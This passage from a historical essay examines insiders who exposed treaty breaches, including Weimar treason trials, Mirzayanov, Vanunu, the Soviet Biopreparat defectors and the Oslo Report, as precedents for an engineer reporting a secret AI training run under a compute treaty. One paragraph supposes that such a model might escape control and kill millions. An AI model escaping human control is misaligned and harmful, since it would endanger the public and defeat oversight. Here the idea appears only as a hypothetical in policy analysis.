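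In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, over unpaid reparations. That August, Ebermayer appeared in person for the case against Oehme. The judges now ruled that a report could be treason even if it acknowledged the government's efforts to restrain the nationalists. By 1925, Germany was negotiating the Locarno treaties with its former enemies, and Ebermayer had returned to his narrow view. The ministries agreed to suspend all pending cases to avoid disturbing the talks.

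The treason clause did not change in those three years, but the cases differed in whether foreign troops were advancing or diplomats were talking. The Ruhr occupation was the closest the republic came to war in these cases, and it removed most of the sympathy a defendant might have expected. The republican press did not contest Oehme's conviction, and one prominent liberal journalist praised the judges' objectivity.

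Whether the reports were true also mattered little. The court declared Oehme's claims untrue but still convicted him of an attempt, because accuracy affected only the sentence. In 1928 the court found that Jacob's claims were false but could still have given the former enemies material for accusations.

Even so, the punishments were mild by the standards of today's espionage laws. The supreme court convicted journalists of this kind of treason in only eleven cases, most of them against people with communist ties. The average sentence was 18 months of fortress detention, the lightest form of imprisonment, and the journalists could go on publishing from their cells. Tscheu finds little lasting deterrent effect, and pacifist writers openly mocked the prosecutors.

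Their reports did not stop the rearmament. The German Foreign Office believed that the Allied governments already knew about most of the breaches and tolerated them to some extent. It worried more about voters in France and Britain. The Allied inspectors left Germany in 1927, and the League of Nations inherited a right to investigate but never used it. Publicity did cause trouble at home in December 1926, when a former chancellor, Philipp Scheidemann, told parliament about the army's dealings with the Soviet Union and the cabinet fell the next day. But the flying school in Russia stayed open until 1933, and later cabinets took over the army's illegal programme and funded it.

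Ossietzky's daughter tried to reopen the case after German reunification, and the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) finally refused in December 1992. German courts can reopen a final judgment only on narrow grounds, such as new facts, and a mistaken reading of the law is not one of them. The judges therefore considered whether foreign governments had already known the precise details on which the conviction rested, and did not decide whether exposing a treaty breach should ever have counted as treason.

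The daughter's experts could not prove that the Allies had already known what the article revealed. The French intelligence report they relied on was dated six days after the article. One historian concluded that the article had added some details to what the Allies knew, and the court treated this as confirmation that secrets had reached a foreign government. The same problem would arise with any treaty report, because the engineer helps the inspectors mainly by telling them something new, and doing so gives away a secret.

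### Vil Mirzayanov

Mirzayanov had worked for more than 25 years at the Moscow institute that designed Soviet chemical weapons, where he came to run the department responsible for hiding its work from foreign intelligence. Part of his job was to measure traces of poison outside the plants, because a foreign spy might collect the same samples. He found concentrations far above the safe limit.

Vil Mirzayanov's first newspaper article, in October 1991, attracted little attention. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a second in *Moscow News*. They wrote that the institute where Mirzayanov had worked had developed a new nerve agent deadlier than anything in Western arsenals, and had continued the work while Soviet and Russian diplomats negotiated a ban. Earlier that month, negotiators in Geneva had completed the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The agent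 belongs to the family now known as Novichok.

Security officers arrested Mirzayanov in October, and prosecutors charged him with disclosing state secrets. He had published no formulas or test site locations. The rules defining what counted as secret were unpublished, and Russia's new constitution, adopted in December 1993, barred the state from enforcing unpublished rules that affect people's rights. When the closed trial began in January 1994, he refused to take part and the judge jailed him. Foreign scientists and diplomats protested. In March the prosecutors dropped the case, stating that he had committed no crime. He spent about five weeks in custody in total and later moved to the United States.

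Mirzayanov was lucky in his timing. Russia wanted Western money and a place in the new treaty, much as Germany had wanted the Locarno agreements, and conviction in Russian courts was not yet almost certain, as it is today. The prosecution also faced the same difficulty as Ebermayer, because its experts had to state that the weapons existed in order to show that Mirzayanov had revealed a secret.

The disclosure had little effect on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but its declarations and routine inspections depend heavily on lists of named chemicals, and the new agents were not on them. Russia joined in 1997 and declared about 40,000 tonnes of older agents but no Novichok. International inspectors certified the destruction of the declared stockpile in September 2017, and less than six months later attackers used a Novichok agent against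 the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. The treaty's members added the Novichok family to the lists in November 2019, 27 years after the article in *Moscow News*.

Other governments had some reason to keep quiet, because naming a chemical on a public list helps anyone who wants to make it. In a leaked 2009 cable, the State Department told American diplomats not to start conversations about Mirzayanov's memoir, which contained chemical formulas.

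### Mordechai Vanunu

Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its nuclear weapons programme broke no treaty limit, and Vanunu could not claim to be enforcing an agreement that his state had signed.

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at the Dimona nuclear centre in the Negev desert. He smuggled in a camera and took 57 photographs. He left his job in 1985 and gave the material to the *Sunday Times* in London the next year. The newspaper asked nuclear weapons experts to check his account before publishing it. Israeli leaders did not want to damage relations with Margaret Thatcher's government by seizing him in Britain, according to The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*, so a female agent lured him to Rome. Israeli agents drugged and abducted him there on 30 September 1986, five days before the story appeared.

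Vanunu was convicted of treason, aggravated espionage and collecting secret information with intent to harm state security (The Jewish Press, 2019). The treason charge was for aiding the enemy in wartime. Israel was not fighting a major war in 1986, but *Europe Peace Group Voices 'Profound Shock' at Vanunu Spy Conviction* (Los Angeles Times) explained that it was still technically at war with most Arab countries. The maximum penalty was death. The judges sentenced him to 18 years, and he spent 11 of them in solitary confinement.

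On appeal, Vanunu's lawyer, Avigdor Feldman, argued that giving information to a London newspaper was neither espionage nor treason, because Vanunu had not passed it to the enemy. The Supreme Court rejected the appeal, according to JTA's *High Court Rejects Vanunu's Appeal, Will Decide on Publishing Decision*. An engineer therefore cannot rely on a neutral recipient to protect her, because a court can treat disclosure to a third party as help to the enemy even if she never contacted the enemy.

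Vanunu left prison in 2004, but an army commander restricted his movements and contacts, and the interior minister barred him from leaving the country. His lawyers asked the Supreme Court to cancel both orders and strike down the 1945 emergency regulations, as Vice-President Mazza recorded in the judgment. VOA reported that the court accepted the security services' claim that Vanunu had secrets he had not yet revealed and would reveal them if he could. That reasoning could justify restrictions for as long as he remembers his work. In September 2026, Hall wrote in *40 years later* that Vanunu still may not leave Israel or speak to foreigners.

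Vanunu's account greatly improved outsiders' knowledge of the programme. Independent experts concluded from it that Israel had between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, according to Dawn's *Whistleblower Vanunu loses bid to leave Israel*. But Israel still neither confirms nor denies having them, and it still does not allow international inspectors into Dimona. The National's *Nuclear Israel in the spotlight* (2026) last month reported research showing further construction there.

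### Can publicity enforce a treaty?

Ossietzky, Mirzayanov and Vanunu were broadly right about what their governments were doing, but none of them stopped it. Their information reached other governments that might have acted, but the Allies had lost interest in enforcing the Treaty of Versailles, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not press Russia about the new agents, and no treaty obliged Israel to open Dimona to inspectors.

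Three cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and these are famous partly because the state pursued the people involved. Publicity had a better result in August 2002, when an Iranian opposition group held a press conference about a hidden nuclear site at Natanz. Nobody has established where the group got its information, so the disclosure may not count as insider reporting. Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors already working in the country visited Natanz six months later. Publicity seems to work best when inspectors can follow it up and governments want them to.

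Going public can also put pressure on a government that cares about foreign opinion. The German Foreign Office often had cases dropped for this reason, and after the Ossietzky verdict it told foreign critics, falsely, that the court had convicted him only of attempted treason. A government at war has less reason to worry about foreign opinion, because its allies need it and its enemies already believe the worst. It can also try the engineer in secret without announcing the verdict, and the country's newspapers may be censored. The engineer would then face most of the dangers of going public without much of the diplomatic pressure that helped Mirzayanov.

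### The argument that reporting is betrayal

The German judges were applying a moral argument that many people accept, and the engineer may accept it herself. It runs as follows:

1. Citizens owe loyalty to their state.
2. The state keeps military secrets in order to protect their fellow citizens.
3. One person has no right to decide for everyone which secrets to give away.
4. Someone who objects can use lawful routes inside the country.

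If all this is true, a person who goes to outsiders betrays the country.

Westeren's *Against Treason* offers an argument for loyalty that applies even if the engineer never promised any. It holds that treason is wrong because it undermines the state, which people need in order to meet their obligations to one another, whatever they feel about it or have promised. George Blake, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, claimed that he did not feel British, but that claim does not answer this argument. Most versions of the argument apply only to states that meet a minimum standard of justice.

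The philosopher Cécile Fabre agrees that treason needs a justification but thinks it can have one. According to a summary by All Souls College, she holds that people may betray their government, and sometimes must, if this prevents serious violations of fundamental rights. Exposing nerve agents is easier to justify by this test than exposing eighty disguised aircraft. An AI model trained above the cap has not yet harmed anyone, so the engineer's justification depends on how dangerous such models are, and her government and the treaty's other members may disagree about that.

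She can also argue, without relying on the danger, that her state ratified the treaty and that by reporting the breach she is holding it to its commitment. Küster and Jacob similarly argued that they were supporting Germany's official policy of reconciliation, but the Foreign Office's expert told the court that they were not. As their case shows, this argument is limited because a government can sign a treaty, cheat on it and regard both as serving the state.

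According to a review of Fabre's *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022), Fabre treats secrecy as part of a government's responsibility to keep its people safe. That responsibility justifies only the secrets that do keep them safe. Mirzayanov's institute was hiding a weapon and also the poison in its own surroundings. A hidden AI programme might also make citizens less safe, if rivals find out and start their own or attack first. But the details that make a report credible are often the ones that do military harm. The German court convicted Ossietzky partly for publishing the number of aircraft.

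The objection that one person should not decide for everyone is harder to answer, because people who expose secrets sometimes get the facts wrong. Jacob wrote that many of the eighty soldiers who drowned in a ferry accident in 1925 were illegal volunteers. According to Tscheu, the prosecutors' files suggest that this claim was false and rested mainly on hearsay. In wartime, such a mistake could give another state a pretext to attack.

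The best reply is that a few officials have already decided for everyone, by hiding the breach from the parliament and public in whose name the state signed the treaty. An insider who writes to the inspectors refers the question to a body that her state agreed should examine it. The inspectors can check her claim and drop it if she is wrong. This reply is much weaker for someone who goes to a newspaper, because nobody can withdraw a secret once it is published.

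Complaining internally is worth trying only when someone with power might object to the breach. In 1928 the court held it against Küster and Jacob that they had published without first complaining to the authorities. Their lawyers answered that the defence ministry never responded to such complaints. The new defence minister, Wilhelm Groener, confirmed that in the mid-1920s the ministry and the troops had worked against each other, and that it had been unclear where a complaint should go. The judges considered this irrelevant because neither man had tried to complain. By 1931 the government was supporting the illegal programme, so the authorities who could hear a complaint included the people responsible for it.

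Like the legal objections to a public-interest defence, the moral argument is therefore weakest against a short peacetime report to an agreed inspectorate.

### When the report would help an enemy win

Suppose the engineer's country is fighting off an invasion. The army uses the illegal model to direct its air defences and would probably lose a city without it. The inspectors are neutral, but the treaty requires them to tell every member, including the invader, about any violation. If she reports the warehouse, the invader will bomb it.

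On these facts she should probably keep quiet. The secret is directly protecting her fellow citizens, and their lives seem a stronger reason than her state's promise to the other members. According to another review of *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, Fabre also holds that a regime with unjust designs on another country may not spy out that country's important secrets, though she allows exceptions.

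The answer changes if the engineer's country is the invader. The enemy is then the victim of the attack, and her silence helps the attack continue. A report is therefore not wrong merely because it would help the enemy. The German judges' rule allowed no such distinction, since it told citizens to put the good of their own state first. A wartime government will tell its people that they are defending themselves, so she could easily be mistaken about whether her country is the invader.

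The hardest case is one where the model is dangerous to both sides. Suppose that reporting it would raise the chance of defeat by ten percentage points, and that defeat would kill 50,000 people. The report would then cause 5,000 deaths on average. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping control and killing 100 million people, and the report would remove that risk, it would save 10,000 lives on average. If the chance is one in 100,000, it would save only 1,000, and she should keep quiet. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the decision depends on a probability that nobody can currently estimate to within a factor of ten. A cooling engineer is especially poorly placed to estimate it, though someone who works on the model might do somewhat better.

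Even if reporting would be right, it is hard to say she has a duty to report when the likely penalty is death or decades in prison. Much of the moral difficulty comes from the rule that the inspectors must tell the invader what they learn. If they could keep the address secret while they confirmed the breach and pressed her government to stop, she could report it at far less risk to the people around her.

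## What did the Biopreparat defections reveal, and what did they change?

Unlike Ossietzky, Mirzayanov and Vanunu, who went to the press, Vladimir Pasechnik took his secrets to a foreign government. He ran a Soviet weapons laboratory until October 1989, when he defected to Britain and described Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency that was developing biological weapons in breach of a treaty. The British and American governments believed him and protested to Moscow, and their inspectors visited his old laboratory fifteen months after he left.

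Few defectors have done as much for an arms treaty as Pasechnik did for the Biological Weapons Convention. But he defected more than fourteen years after it came into force, and the inspections he made possible never reached the military laboratories at the centre of the programme.

### How Biopreparat kept its secret

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Britain's draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). In late 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, later wrote that the generals had told the diplomats to sign because,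 without inspections, nobody would find out.

Biopreparat was founded in April 1974 as a civilian front for the expansion. It did some real pharmaceutical work, but its main task was to use new genetic engineering methods to turn diseases such as plague and smallpox into better weapons. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993) gives Pasechnik's figure of 25,000 employees, and later estimates range from 30,000 to 40,000. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, gives a figure of 65,000, but this covers the entire Soviet effort, including several ministries.

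Slides from the University of Maryland (2013), where Leitenberg works, describe three layers of explanation, which staff called legends. Neighbours heard that an institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of the work. Staff with some clearance heard that they were developing defences against germ attacks. Managers admitted the offensive purpose only to people with the highest clearance. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, that meant 30 of 4,200 employees.

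Many of the others must have guessed what the work was for. Igor Domaradsky, a senior geneticist in the programme, remarked that only someone with milk still on their lips could fail to understand it. Compartmentalisation probably did more to stop people proving the work's purpose than to stop them suspecting it.

In every institute, two departments of the KGB, the Soviet security service, controlled the documents and all communication with the outside. Ken Alibek was Biopreparat's second-in-command and later defected himself. His book *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes guards collecting everyone's notes after a meeting, and scientists who had to take their holidays together at the same state camp. Staff often could not attend conferences abroad, and Domaradsky had to turn down foreign invitations by pretending he had broken his leg or had trouble at home.

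The state also hid the treaty. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the articles containing the ban. Biopreparat's scientists say nobody told them about the treaty, and Pasechnik said he learned of it only after he defected. People cannot report a breach of a rule they have never heard of. The cooling engineer would have the same problem if her government never published the training cap, or published it without the number.

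Scientists at the military institutes did know about the treaty, but their superiors told them that the Americans were cheating too. This was false, although the United States had helped to spread the idea. After President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was continuing in secret. The White House found out and stopped the deception in 1971. Leitenberg found no trace of the deception in the Soviet leadership's papers and doubts that it influenced the Soviet decision to cheat. The deception is still an awkward precedent for a treaty that relies on insiders, because a government used a supposed insider to plant a false report about its own compliance.

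### Sverdlovsk and other early clues

The secret nearly came out in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but the CIA correctly suspected that spores had escaped from a military biological plant just upwind of the affected district. Alibek said in PBS Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that the plant made anthrax weapons and stockpiled hundreds of tons of them.

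The outbreak gave the West a warning but no proof. Outsiders could not visit the city, and some respected scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, changed his mind after he took a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992, 13 years after the deaths, and compared the victims' whereabouts with the wind records.

The sceptics also had some reason to distrust Washington. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins, known as "yellow rain", for use in South-East Asia. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Soviet programme never produced such toxins.

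Christopher Davis joined the biological side of British defence intelligence in this atmosphere. In PBS Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he recalls that by the second half of the 1980s he and his colleagues were convinced that the Soviet Union had a large secret programme. He says they knew "quite a lot of the bones" but had few details about the weapons. Analysts could accept that uncertainty, but presidents and prime ministers were much less willing to accuse Mikhail Gorbachev, the reforming Soviet leader, on such incomplete evidence.

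### A business trip to France

Pasechnik had run the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad since the mid-1970s. Its staff of about 400 worked on processes and equipment, such as a mill that used a blast of air to grind dried microbes into powder. From 1985 Biopreparat's council ordered the institute to concentrate on plague. Pasechnik told Urban that he came to feel disgusted by the work and wanted to help stop it.

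Pasechnik began planning to leave in 1988, but the authorities had never let him travel abroad. In 1989 a French manufacturer of laboratory equipment invited him to visit, and Alibek approved the trip as a reward for hard work. Alibek later remembered Pasechnik saying around that time that he was 51, would soon be forced to retire and did not know whether he had achieved what he wanted.

Pasechnik flew to France in October with a colleague. While they were there, Biopreparat called its directors to a conference near Moscow, and Pasechnik told the colleague that he would fly home a day early to prepare. On the morning of his flight, the colleague found him lying fully dressed on his bed. There were cigarette ends all over the floor, though Pasechnik did not smoke. Pasechnik hugged him and said *proshchai*, the Russian word for a final goodbye. His wife was waiting for him at the airport in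 Moscow, but he went to the British embassy in Paris, and the British flew him to England. (Urban's article says he defected on a trip to Britain, but the other accounts agree on Paris.)

No scientist or technician had defected from Biopreparat in the fifteen years before Pasechnik did, which implies a very low leak rate for an organisation of its size. His superiors looked for someone to blame. They questioned Alibek about the travel permit, and a KGB officer told him that a psychic had seen Pasechnik on a large island, which Alibek took for a clumsy test of whether he already knew. At a later meeting one official proposed killing Pasechnik, but a KGB colonel cut the discussion short. Pasechnik lived in England until he died of a stroke in 2001.

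### What Pasechnik said, and how analysts tested it

Davis remembers his heart sinking at the first report of what Pasechnik had said, because it described a strategic programme. The Soviet Union was preparing weapons meant to decide a whole war by infecting civilian populations, in some cases with diseases that would spread from person to person. Pasechnik described a network of institutes across the country, what each one did and how their work fitted together.

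British officials questioned him for months and brought in the Americans early. They could compare his account with satellite images and intelligence from the previous decade. He was a well-placed witness, but his knowledge had obvious gaps. His institute was in the middle of a city and used harmless vaccine strains, so he had never made a finished weapon, and much of what he knew about production came from other people. He does not seem to have exaggerated to fill those gaps. He told Urban that the work on antibiotic-resistant plague had not succeeded by the time he left, and that he doubted plague shells would be useful in battle, since the fighting would be over before the soldiers fell ill.

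The analysts had believed the programme existed before they met him. He made their leaders more willing to act, because he could give names, places and purposes that a diplomat could put to a Soviet minister.

### The private protest

On 14 May 1990, more than six months after the defection, the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. Other accounts date the protest earlier, but *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) relies on notes a Soviet deputy foreign minister took at the meeting. President Bush had met Gorbachev at Malta the previous December without mentioning the subject.

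The protest was secret, as was Pasechnik's name, which the British press first printed in January 1993. The British and American governments were negotiating with Gorbachev about German reunification and deep cuts in nuclear and conventional forces, and they feared a public quarrel would endanger those talks and weaken him at home. They also thought private pressure would be enough. According to Leitenberg, they raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991.

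Biopreparat had prepared for foreign inspectors. In 1988 Gorbachev signed a decree ordering mobile production equipment that could be moved before they arrived. Alibek was in charge of preparing the sites for foreign visitors and had the equivalent of $400,000 to spend on cover stories. His staff drew up blueprints for an imaginary biodefence plant and wrote a manual of answers for employees to memorise. A colonel warned Alibek that only the most gullible visitor would believe the giant fermenters made pesticides, and Alibek told him to try harder.

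The deception extended to the Soviet government itself. According to both Alibek and the University of Maryland slides, only four people at the top knew everything: Gorbachev, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry. Diplomats had to sign denials that others had written. When Alibek brought one to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, Karpov said, "I know that none of what's written here is true," and then signed it.

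Treaty drafters cannot assume that a report will strengthen honest officials in the inspected state. In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry suggested being a little more open about Sverdlovsk, but Karpov withdrew the idea after the defence minister objected that it would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said before. According to Alibek, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was furious to learn about the programme from foreigners. Yet on 1 August 1990 he told the US secretary of state, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons", reading from notes that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office. Gorbachev also denied it to Bush and Thatcher.

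Alibek thinks the West's discretion was a mistake because it gave Biopreparat two more years to develop weapons. But publicity would have endangered treaties that removed tens of thousands of tanks from Europe, and might have helped the hardliners who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. It is hard to say that Bush and Thatcher chose wrongly. The episode shows that even when a report is true and specific, and a government believes it, the government will still weigh it against everything else it wants from the violator.

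### What the inspectors saw in 1991

Gorbachev agreed to let a British and American team visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The two governments chose sites that Pasechnik knew well. The Soviets spent months negotiating the terms and used the time to clean up the sites. The team had two weeks, could not film and had to sit through long speeches.

| Site | What the inspectors found | What their hosts told them |
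|---|---|---|
| Obolensk, near Moscow | A steel test chamber with a badly dented door | Workmen had used a hammer to make the door fit |
| Obolensk | Locked plague laboratories | Quarantine rules forbade entry |
| Vector, in Siberia | Technical staff who said they were studying smallpox | Senior officials said they were not |
| Leningrad | Milling machines | The machines ground salt |
| Leningrad | Chambers for testing explosions | They were for agricultural projects |

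The light in the test chamber at Obolensk did not work. When a colleague handed Davis a small torch, one of their hosts seized Davis's hand and held it for several minutes, apparently thinking the torch was a secret sampling device. Dents in the chamber suggested that someone had set off explosions inside to see how the blasts scattered microbes.

The visitors left more suspicious than before and sure that Pasechnik had told the truth about these sites, but they had no single piece of evidence that would have forced a confession. Almost every object they saw had a conceivable civilian use, and without an informant they might have accepted some of the explanations. A room full of AI chips is at least as ambiguous, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one.

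### The departures of 1992

Moscow insisted on visiting American sites in return, and a Soviet team toured four of them in December 1991. The team saw derelict filling lines and rusting equipment from before 1969, and the Soviet side claimed that the Americans had mothballed their programme and could restart it. The British regarded the demand for return visits as a distraction, because it let Moscow answer every accusation with one of its own.

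Alibek was a member of that team. By his own account, the trip convinced him that the United States had no offensive programme and that his superiors had lied to him for years. He resigned from Biopreparat in 1992 and left for America with his family that autumn. The return visits did little to reassure the Soviet government, but they gave Alibek, the programme's second-in-command, a reason to leave. An AI treaty that let engineers from each side visit the other's sites might give some of them a similar reason to leave.

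Sergei Popov, a geneticist who had worked at both Vector and Obolensk, left the same year. He went first to Britain, with the help of a scientist he had met there on an exchange visit in 1980, and later moved to the United States. Popov had more direct experience of the laboratory research than Pasechnik or Alibek, and he later spoke publicly about experiments that added genes to bacteria to make them cause unfamiliar illnesses.

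By then the Soviet Union no longer existed. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, privately told British leaders in early 1992 that the programme was real and still running. He banned it by decree in April and admitted it publicly. Yeltsin had good reason to be frank, since he was exposing his predecessor's misconduct. He also promised to dismiss the officials who had run the programme, but did not. General Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat since 1980, kept his post until 2001.

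Another employee of Pasechnik's old institute defected in 1992 and reported that the work was continuing. In August the British foreign secretary and his American counterpart wrote to Moscow about the new information, saying that parts of the programme were going on without Yeltsin's knowledge, including work towards mass-producing a plague strain that antibiotics could not treat. Three weeks later Russia signed an agreement on inspections, so this defector may have had a greater effect on diplomacy than Alibek, who is much more famous.

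### The trilateral inspections

In the Trilateral Statement of September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their non-military biological sites to one another at any time, provided that commercial secrets were protected. According to Leitenberg, Russia also committed to giving access to its defence ministry's laboratories.

The first test was an inquiry into the Leningrad institute that November. A commission of Russian academics ran it, but the British and American observers ended up asking the questions. The commission found nothing improper, while the observers were dismayed by the work still going on at the institute.

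British and American teams visited three new sites and returned to Obolensk in October 1993 and January 1994, usually with a day's notice and sometimes a weekend's. Alibek's information helped them plan the visits. At the three new sites they found signs that a weapons programme had existed since 1975, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and space for machines to fill weapons. But Russia defined a site by its legal ownership, so inspectors who wanted to see a neighbouring building that belonged to a different organisation had to give up a visit somewhere else.

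Russian teams visited sites in America and Britain in early 1994. Two of the sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the teams in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The visits turned the American drug industry against biological inspections, and its hostility contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a draft inspection system for the whole convention. Pasechnik's defection therefore led indirectly to opposition to the kind of inspections that the convention lacked. AI companies also have trade secrets, so supporters of an AI treaty should expect similar resistance.

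The talks then turned to rules and definitions. Russia wanted everything settled before anyone could visit a military site, and it demanded access to American medical laboratories overseas. The Russian foreign minister sent the last letter in April 1996, and Washington did not answer it. No inspector from either country had entered a Russian military laboratory.

### How reliable was Alibek?

Alibek had held a much higher post than Pasechnik and became far better known. Many popular accounts of the programme still rely on his 1999 book *Biohazard*, though specialists trust only parts of it.

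In a letter to a colleague, Meselson (2000) accepted what Alibek wrote about his own work at Stepnogorsk, the anthrax factory he had managed in Kazakhstan, but thought much of the rest needed independent confirmation. Alibek dated the Sverdlovsk accident to 30 March 1979, when the wind was blowing in the opposite direction from the one that carried the spores over the victims. Meselson and his colleagues had told him this months before publication, but he did not change the date. Meselson concluded that Alibek was careless about checking what he heard from others.

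Alibek is a partial exception to the rule this suggests, which is to believe what an insider saw and doubt what he heard. *Biohazard* opens with a 1988 meeting at which he says he and three colonels planned to load anthrax onto SS-18 missiles aimed at American cities. But according to the University of Maryland slides, Alibek did not mention these missiles when American officials debriefed him, and US intelligence does not believe the weapon existed. Leitenberg found no evidence of any intercontinental missile with a biological warhead. If he is right, the programme threatened Europe and China far more than the United States.

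Alibek also came to have a financial interest in the threat of biological attack. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that he was raising money for a drug factory in Ukraine and hoped to sell its products to the US government's emergency stockpile. He told the paper that such an attack could kill "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of people.

None of this undermines the main charge. Pasechnik, Popov, the inspectors and the Soviet leadership's own papers all support it, and Yeltsin confirmed it. But if Alibek had been the only source, a government could have used the errors to dismiss everything he said. His earliest statements, made in private to people who could challenge them, seem more trustworthy than those he made years later to the public.

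### What the defectors changed

The defectors gave the West a reliable picture of Biopreparat. Their evidence was good enough for two governments to confront the Soviet Union, and it led to the first inspections of Soviet biological laboratories and contributed to Yeltsin's admission.

It is less clear that the defections ended the programme. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had started discussing the destruction of its biological stockpiles in November 1986, three years before Pasechnik left, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring inspectors. The institutes then ran short of money in the economic collapse of the early 1990s, and some scientists went six months without pay. American and European aid gave the civilian institutes new work and seems to have secured more access for foreigners than fifteen protests did. According to Leitenberg, that access was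 finally enough to confirm that the institutes' work was legitimate.

The defectors provided no early warning. Biopreparat had already tested weapons and built the factories to mass-produce them by the time Pasechnik reached Paris. An AI treaty would need much faster warning, since a hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the strictest proposed cap in a month.

The defections also revealed little about the military side of the programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points out that public knowledge of the programme comes from people who worked in its civilian half and were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions or how the army meant to use the weapons. Nobody from the military institutes has supplied that information. The three main institutes were still closed to foreigners in 2014, when Leitenberg testified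 to Congress that there was no way of knowing whether their offensive work had stopped. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials have gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. The US State Department has said in its compliance reports since 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive programme.

### Which conditions would a war remove?

Pasechnik could not have defected as he did without a business trip. Getting one took him about a year, even though he directed an important institute and the Soviet Union was eager for Western equipment. A wartime government would cut such trips back sharply, and sanctions would probably have stopped the French company from inviting him. The cooling engineer has even less chance of a trip, because employers rarely send maintenance staff abroad. Her best hope might be a trip to a neutral country that still sells her employer spare parts.

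The inspections depended on improved relations between the Soviet Union and the West. Gorbachev let the teams in because he wanted something from the governments that sent them, and even then they saw only what his officials had prepared. Countries at war have little to offer each other in return for such access.

The later departures depended on the Soviet state falling apart. Alibek could take his family in 1992, whereas Pasechnik had left his wife waiting at an airport. Wars sometimes destroy governments, and insiders may then talk freely, but a treaty needs their information earlier.

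The receiving government would also behave differently in wartime. Britain and America did not want to embarrass Gorbachev, so they kept the story quiet for more than two years, which made it difficult to dismiss as propaganda. A government at war with the violator would want to publish the engineer's story at once, or bomb the warehouse, and neutral members of the treaty would have good reason to doubt its claims.

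Some of what helped in 1989 would still be available in wartime, including satellite pictures, analysts' files and a government eager to listen to any defector who got out. War can also supply new informants. Zilinskas describes how German intelligence officers questioned Soviet prisoners of war after the invasion of 1941, looking for men who had worked at military facilities in peacetime. Some of what they learned about the early Soviet germ programme was wrong, but much of it was useful. The Americans obtained it in 1945, after capturing two of the officers who had collected it.

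## Has insider reporting worked between states at war?

Insiders have passed accurate secrets to an enemy in wartime, and the enemy has sometimes believed them. But in the best-known cases, the recipient used the information to fight the war or build weapons, not to enforce a treaty. Three cases from Nazi Germany had very different results.

| Insider | Route | Delay | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Ferdinand Mayer, 1939 | Anonymous letters to the British legation in neutral Norway | Days | Helped Britain anticipate German radar, navigation beams and rockets |
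| Paul Rosbaud, 1939 to 1945 | MI6 officers, then couriers through occupied Norway to neutral Sweden | Unclear for most reports | Supported the British view that Germany was not close to an atomic bomb |
| Fritz Houtermans, 1941 | A message memorised by an emigrant, Fritz Reiche, on his way to the neutral United States | Weeks | Little or none |

### The Oslo Report

Mayer directed a research laboratory at Siemens in Berlin. After Germany invaded Poland, he decided to tell the British what he knew about German weapons. He arranged a business trip to Oslo, borrowed a typewriter from his hotel and typed seven pages over two days. He first wrote to the British naval attaché, asking him to have the BBC change the opening words of its German programme if Britain wanted the information. The BBC made the change, and about a week later a parcel arrived with the report and an electronic tube from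 an experimental fuse.

MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, gave the parcel to R. V. Jones, a young physicist who had just taken charge of its scientific intelligence. *Who was the Oslo person?* reproduces Jones's memories of that evening and much of the report. Mayer wrote that German radar had picked up British bombers 120 kilometres from the coast, and he suggested how to jam it. He also explained how a ground station could measure a bomber's distance by radio. The station sends out a low-frequency signal, the aircraft returns it, and the two signals differ by a phase angle of

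4πfa ÷ c,

where f is the frequency, a is the distance and c is the speed of light. Mayer said that a frequency of 150 cycles per second would give an unambiguous reading up to 1,000 kilometres, and the formula gives the same answer. A physicist in London could therefore confirm that the method made sense without having a single source in Germany.

Much of Whitehall still doubted the report. The Admiralty thought it was too good to be true and suspected a trick by German military intelligence. The doubters argued that one person could not know so much about the army, navy and air force, because the three services would hide their work from one another, as Britain's did. The objection was reasonable, but Siemens worked for all three services.

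The report also contained bad mistakes. Mayer thought Germany was probably making 5,000 Junkers 88 bombers a month, but its factories made only about 15,000 in the whole war. Some of his information was second-hand. Other claims sounded wrong but were broadly right. For example, he described a rocket 80 centimetres across when British engineers were working on rockets about a tenth as wide.

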